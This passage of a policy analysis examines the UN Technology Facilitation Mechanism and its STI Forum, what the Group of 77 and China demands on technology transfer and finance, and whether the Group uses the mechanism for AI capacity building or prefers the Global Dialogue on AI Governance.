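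Members' speeches show why the Group agrees more easily on the principle of technology transfer than on the details. Zambia wanted transfer and concessional finance for clean energy. Peru, a large producer of copper and zinc, wanted to do more than supply minerals to other countries' technology industries. China presented itself as a source of technology and described transfers to the Global South under its Belt and Road programme. A demand that specified who should supply what, and at what price, could create obligations for China as well as for Europe or the United States.

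The EU did single out the mechanism's efforts, and said that countries looked to the UN for leadership in protecting science and technology. Its position has changed less since 2014 than this suggests, because the 2015 terms left the EU little to object to and it now helps to run one of the mechanism's programmes.

### What the mechanism has delivered

Bjørg Sandkjær, an Assistant Secretary-General at DESA, reported to the same session on four areas of the mechanism's work.

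**Obstacles to the spread of technology.** The inter-agency task team has begun to assess what hampers the international spread of technologies for the goals, especially those with low or zero emissions. It will publish the findings for the forum and for talks on development finance. This work is the closest to the Group's main demand, and Sandkjær linked it to the Sevilla Commitment. Developed and developing countries seem to have had less trouble with that text than with its predecessor in Addis Ababa. During the negotiations, the Group of 77 and China (2025) noted that many delegations held similar views on the technology chapter. Still, the result so far is another study, 14 years after Rio+20 commissioned one. Its focus also resembles the restriction to clean technology that the Group worked to remove before 2015.

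**National roadmaps** are plans that align a country's science and technology policy with the Sustainable Development Goals. The 2018 forum called for them, as IISD's *Third STI Forum Calls for National Roadmaps, Technology Regulations* (2018) reports. The roadmap programme is now expanding beyond its first pilot countries, in partnership with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and has added work on climate action in small island states. In April 2026, participants at a workshop in Cabo Verde reviewed baseline data and worked on the country's roadmap.

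A roadmap can help a government decide what to ask for, but it does not provide the money. Uganda, which wanted finance, told the forum that its national development plan was more than 96 per cent aligned with the goals but that most of its technology projects had not reached scale. One of the science briefs that the ten advisers provided for the forum makes a related criticism and recommends moving beyond roadmaps to systems that countries can deploy.

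**Gender equality.** Sandkjær said efforts were continuing to close the digital gender gap and bring more women into scientific education, jobs and leadership, but gave no figures. The Group has not raised the subject in any of its available forum statements since 2018.

**The call for innovations.** The 2026 call drew applications from 924 people or teams. DESA published 60 of the entries in a book, and the ten advisers chose ten to present in New York. Nine of the ten came from countries in the Group, including a Nigerian scheme that turns electronic waste into affordable solar power and a Ghanaian system that cleans household wastewater for irrigation. DESA also planned a side event with advice on intellectual property and financing, followed by meetings between the innovators and possible partners. This is a reasonable use of the forum's "matchmaking" mandate and probably valuable to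 the people chosen. But it helps inventors in the South find backers, whereas the Group mainly asks for technology that others already own. The United Nations page for the forum features the later success of an Ethiopian innovator but does not give the number of participants who found a partner or an investor.

The online platform was not among the four areas, although the Group had called for it in 2018 and 2019. Neither Sandkjær's report nor the co-chairs' summary cites an independent evaluation or gives figures for the platform's use or the mechanism's staff and budget.

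The mechanism shows some signs of being short of money. IISD reported that officials at the 2017 forum discussed its financing difficulties, and DESA thanked a private sponsor, the PVBLIC Foundation, for financial support of the 2026 forum. In a statement on 28 May, the Group of 77 and China (2026) supported UN80, a wide reform of the UN now under way, but insisted that it must not dilute development mandates. The statement did not mention the mechanism, which is more exposed to cuts than most because it relies on the budgets and staff of other UN bodies. If DESA or UNCTAD has to cut posts, the mechanism could shrink without any government voting to reduce it.

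### Is the forum only talk?

Critics of the forum can point to the Co-Chairs' summary. Apart from one on AI, its recommendations for the mechanism are to keep strengthening its role as a UN platform for dialogue and partnerships, further support scientific cooperation, and keep capacity building, local innovation and digital infrastructure in developing countries among its "central priorities". They set no deadline and identify no source of money. The summary mentions technology transfer and aid in its account of the ministerial session but not in any of the recommendations. It omits the Group's objection to unilateral measures, and the nearest passage is a warning about restrictions on scientific collaboration.

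The forum's defenders would say that it should be judged on the connections it makes, because governments set it up to make them. It does bring people together. The 2026 forum had 65 side events, and the organisers included 25 member states, 18 UN entities and 40 universities, laboratories and scientific groups. The roadmaps are a better argument, since they show that an idea from the forum can lead to work in particular countries, even if the forum was not the only cause.

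Attendance and the number of side events measure only activity, however. The UN could fairly easily collect better evidence, such as how many roadmaps have attracted funding or how many innovators have signed an agreement with someone they met. Until it does, the case for the networks rests largely on plausibility. The forum has produced more than talk, but little else on the Group's own central demand.

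Faster technology transfer would not solve everything either. Chola Milambo, the Zambian co-chair, told the forum that the lack of universal access to safe water was "not primarily a technology problem", and blamed inequality, weak institutions and inadequate financing. If he is right, help with institutions and planning is useful even when no technology is transferred, but it does not meet the Group's request for money.

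## Has the Group used the mechanism for AI capacity building and access to AI?

There is little sign that the Group has used the mechanism for either purpose. AI capacity building means helping countries acquire the skills, data, computing power and institutions they need to use, build and govern AI. The Group asks for all of these and for access to AI models. But between April 2025 and July 2026 it took those requests to other parts of the UN, mainly the new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026.

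Nine of the Group's statements from those months deal with AI or with STI more broadly, and none of them names the mechanism. The Group could still have made a request in a longer document, such as the 2025 ministerial declaration or its draft resolution on STI in the United Nations catalogue. But if it regarded the mechanism as a main channel for AI, it would be unlikely to leave it out of all nine statements.

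### One sentence at the forum, a full list two days later

It is unclear when the Group first raised AI at the STI Forum. The 2024 forum would have been an obvious occasion, since its two areas of focus were AI and climate change (United Nations, 2024), but no text of a Group statement from that year has been found.

The Group of 77 and China did not mention AI when it prepared in March 2026 for that year's forum of the mechanism. Its only comment on AI at the forum, on 6 May, was about a different body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In the last sentence of the United Nations transcript, Uruguay said the Group was encouraged by the opportunities that the Global Digital Compact offered developing countries, "especially its global dialogue on AI governance". The Dialogue is one of the results of the Compact, the UN agreement on digital cooperation of September 2024.

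On 8 May, the day after the forum closed, Uruguay spoke for the Group again at a preparatory session for the Dialogue. The Group now asked for better access to data, computing resources and foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build applications. It also wanted "adequate, predictable and accessible" funding, AI systems that work in more languages, and capacity building that includes institutions and research as well as training courses. It said that voluntary approaches were not enough for dealing with systemic risks.

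The Group also sought different terms for technology transfer. At the forum it had asked for concessional and preferential terms, as it does every year. On 8 May it asked for "fair and equitable" terms, which could in principle be market terms. The Group's best-known demand on technology is therefore missing from its most detailed statement on AI, though this may only be a matter of drafting, since the Group also called for affordable access to AI.

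The Group may have said little about AI at the forum because speaking time was short and none of the goals under review was specifically about AI. It also seems to treat AI and STI as separate subjects. The Group told the General Assembly that Kenya had represented it for eight months in the 2025 negotiations on the UN's AI bodies. When Iraq spoke for the Group on digital technology in an Assembly committee that October, it discussed STI at some length but not AI. Members volunteer to negotiate each subject for the Group, so it can easily happen that no one connects the two.

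It is harder to explain in this way an earlier statement that the Group of 77 and China made in April 2025, during the preparations for the Sevilla financing conference, to a panel on "science, technology, innovation and capacity building". The Group asked for financing so that developing countries could build AI capacities and adopt the technology. It proposed sharing successful cases at ECOSOC's financing forum, and wanted to use that forum and the SDG Investment Fair to attract money to projects. The panel's subject closely matched the mechanism's mandate, but the Group did not mention the mechanism.

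### What the mechanism does on AI

The mechanism's work on AI consists mostly of discussion. The potential of AI to address climate change "took centre stage" on the opening day of the 2024 forum, according to the United Nations' *Speakers Focus on Potential of Artificial Intelligence to Address Climate Change* (2024). IISD's *Forum Emphasizes STI as Catalysts for Implementing SDGs, Pact for the Future* (2025) reports that the 2025 forum had a session on making AI accessible and inclusive. The mechanism has also supplied analysis. A draft UN General Assembly resolution recalls that the 2025 forum discussed the mechanism's updated findings on rapid technological change.

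In 2026, AI was one of five subthemes. The Co-Chairs' summary describes the problem much as the Group might. More than two billion people remain offline, while a small number of countries and companies control data centres and computing power. Many developing countries also lack affordable connections, cloud services, digital payment systems and institutions ready to use the technology. Participants saw open models and shared infrastructure as ways to spread the benefits, and closed systems as a risk.

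The session also covered practical matters that speeches on AI governance often skip. Countries need procurement systems, regulators and ministries that coordinate with each other, and without these AI "alone cannot solve sustainability challenges". Elsewhere at the forum, participants discussed the water and electricity that data centres consume. They wanted new centres to reuse treated wastewater and avoid competing with local communities for drinking water. Being able to discuss these issues together is an advantage of dealing with AI in a forum that covers all 17 goals.

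The recommendations are much weaker than the diagnosis. Under paragraph 110, the mechanism should "continue supporting discussions and cooperation on emerging technologies, including AI governance". Paragraph 109 is somewhat more useful to the Group because it makes capacity building and digital infrastructure in developing countries "central priorities" for the mechanism, and a government could interpret that to include computing power. But neither paragraph includes a request for computing time, models or training places. None of the four areas of work that DESA presented to the forum is an AI programme, although three of the ten innovations on show, from Kenya, Egypt and China, use AI.

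The members that spoke most concretely about AI in the ministerial session did not give the mechanism a task either. According to the record produced by United Nations interpreters and speech software, Zambia asked for regional centres of excellence, joint research platforms and lasting finance for AI through development banks and other multilateral lenders. Tunisia described an AI hub that had trained more than 1,000 developers in a year. Lesotho said it had formally submitted its position on AI governance and capacity building and would pursue it at the Dialogue.

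### The channels the Group has used instead

The first of the newer channels was a General Assembly resolution led by China. The 2024 draft, the United Nations' *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, came from 28 named countries. Nearly all were members of the Group, but the Group itself did not submit the draft, so it is evidence of what China and its co-sponsors wanted. The Group did later praise the Assembly's 2024 AI resolutions as a foundation for UN work on AI.

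The Global Digital Compact followed in September 2024 and led to negotiations on two new bodies, a scientific panel on AI and the Dialogue. The Group of 77 began in January 2025 by raising the digital divide. By August, when the Assembly adopted the terms for both bodies, the Group described capacity building as first among its core priorities. It had also pressed for "a clear outcome for the dialogue", perhaps because its members knew from the STI Forum how little a meeting can achieve without one. In September the Group of 77 and China welcomed the Dialogue's launch as a platform for collaboration.

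In January 2026 the Group of 77 and China welcomed a report by the Secretary-General on "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity building. Voluntary financing leaves every government free not to pay. In February, when the Assembly appointed the members of the scientific panel, the Group asked for "affordable and sustainable financing", technology transfer and access to data. It wanted the panel's findings to inform the Dialogue, and regretted that the appointments had gone to a vote.

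At the Dialogue itself, in July, the Group of 77 and China made four requests:

- capacity building as a permanent part of international cooperation, including support for universities, regulators and public administrations;
- steps to put the voluntary financing options into operation;
- a Dialogue that arranges partnerships and technical cooperation as well as debate;
- closer coordination between the panel, the Dialogue and the rest of the UN.

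If this succeeded, the Group said, the Dialogue would become the "principal United Nations platform" linking evidence, policy and implementation on AI. It praised the work of the UN Development Programme, UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the UN's digital technology office. UNESCO and the ITU lead the Dialogue's secretariat and are also founding members of the mechanism's task team. Even so, a country that gets AI training from the ITU is using the mechanism only if the task team helped arrange it.

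Three other channels are open to developing countries, though the Group mentioned none of them in July. One is a UN-promoted network of AI capacity-building centres that started that month. Another is the Group of Friends of International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, an informal set of UN members. Zambia told the STI Forum that the Group of Friends was a "practical platform" for access to AI and technical expertise, but Zambia also co-sponsored China's 2024 draft, so it is not an impartial source. The third is the World AI Cooperation Organization, a separate body that China is promoting.

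### Where China's interests may differ

China develops and sells advanced AI, but it also belongs to the bloc that asks for access to it. One speaker at the 2024 forum named China, the United States, the EU and the UK among the big AI developers, and accused them of competing instead of working together on the goals.

In its statements, the Group asks much less of China than of developed countries. In January 2026 it called for finance and technology transfer "in particular from developed to developing countries". In May it said that the countries and companies controlling data and computing power were "mainly from the North". That is a fair description of the market, which Third World Network reports is dominated by American models. But a poorer member could not use the Group's text to ask China for cheap computing time. The Group also criticises measures that restrict technology flows,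 which suits China because it has faced American controls on advanced chips. For many other members, price and electricity are probably more pressing obstacles than such controls.

None of this amounts to an open dispute. India, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya were not among the 28 countries listed on China's draft, but countries could add their names later, so their absence does not show opposition. Members' speeches do show that China is not the only supplier in the South. Lesotho is upgrading its national computing infrastructure through a UN fund that India finances, and in 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced $1 billion for AI infrastructure and services in African countries. Members with these options have less reason to support a single channel, whether the mechanism or a Chinese organisation.

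### A health model in a least developed country

Suppose the health ministry of a least developed country wants an AI model that finds early signs of disease in medical images. The ministry needs computing time to adapt the model to local patients, and staff who can run it.

The ministry could begin by asking the mechanism's agencies to help assess its needs, because computing time may not be the first thing it lacks. Rita Orji, a computer scientist at Dalhousie University in Canada, gave a similar example at the 2026 forum. She compared a well-equipped North American laboratory, where engineers train such a model, with a rural clinic in south-eastern Nigeria that has one doctor, unreliable power and paper records. She said the model would fail in the clinic because nobody had designed it for those conditions. An assessment might well show that the ministry should pay for digital records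 and a battery system before it rents any processors.

The next step would be a national roadmap, in which the government, with the task team's help, could settle which ministry is responsible, who may use patient data, whether to adapt an open model or license a closed one, and how hospitals will buy the service. It could also show whether farming or weather agencies need computing power too, in which case a shared facility might make more sense than one for health alone.

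The ministry could then look for partners by searching the mechanism's online platform for similar projects and sending someone to the forum to meet agencies, companies and researchers. In 2026 that person could have met the team behind SORA, a Kenyan system that combines weather forecasts, flood models and AI to warn of disease outbreaks. SORA is a different product, but its team might have useful advice on building a health tool for African conditions.

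The mechanism can do no more at this point, because it cannot pay for processors and salaries or make a company license its model. If nobody the ministry meets in New York offers to pay, the ministry will have only a good plan and a list of contacts.

Lesotho is getting its computing infrastructure through the UN–India Development Partnership Fund and works with the UN Development Programme on science and technology education. The ministry could follow its example and apply to the same fund for equipment, or to the Emirati scheme if the country is in Africa, and seek training from the new network of centres. If donors fund the Secretary-General's financing options, these could become another source of support. The ministry could raise the lack of such funding at the Dialogue, but the Dialogue has no computing time to allocate either.

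### Should the Group use the mechanism for AI?

DESA, which runs much of the mechanism, thinks governments should use it more. DESA's Bjørg Sandkjær told the 2026 forum that the mechanism "stands ready" to identify needs, convene partners and help scale up solutions, and that the Global Digital Compact had reinforced it. Gregor Koessler, the Austrian co-chair, argued that new frameworks for governing AI were not enough on their own, and that the forum was one of the few places where governments, scientists and innovators could build trust and agree on priorities. The mechanism's supporters can also point to its agreed mandate, its coverage of every Sustainable Development Goal and the UN technology agencies on its task team.

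The Group's July statement contains perhaps the best argument on this side. The Group said that the UN already had significant expertise and that the challenge was to connect it with member states' needs. It wanted the Dialogue to facilitate partnerships, find openings for technical cooperation and share knowledge. Governments gave the STI Forum and the task team much the same job eleven years earlier. The Group may be asking for a second version of something it already has, and it has not publicly explained why the first would not be enough.

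No government at the 2026 forum is on record arguing that the mechanism should stay out of AI, so the case against using it has to be inferred mainly from where the Group takes its requests. AI makes the mechanism's lack of money a bigger problem, because computing power costs far more than a workshop or a roadmap. Even a strong paragraph on computing power in the Co-Chairs' summary would not commit anyone to act.

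Political attention has also moved to the panel and the Dialogue. Governments spent eight months in 2025 negotiating their terms. Before the July meeting, two networks of civil society groups from developing countries addressed a joint appeal for fairer AI governance to the Dialogue, Third World Network reported. Even the STI Forum's own session on AI discussed how to prepare for the Dialogue.

The Dialogue is not clearly better on finance, though. The Group asked in July for the financing options to be put into operation, which suggests they were not yet paying for much. The Dialogue's higher profile is a good reason to take political demands there, including those on finance and access to models, but it does not justify ignoring the mechanism's more modest services. The Group could ask the task team to add AI to the needs assessments and roadmaps it already supports, so that countries have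 costed projects ready if a fund is created. That would take some staff time from agencies with tight budgets, but no new mandate.
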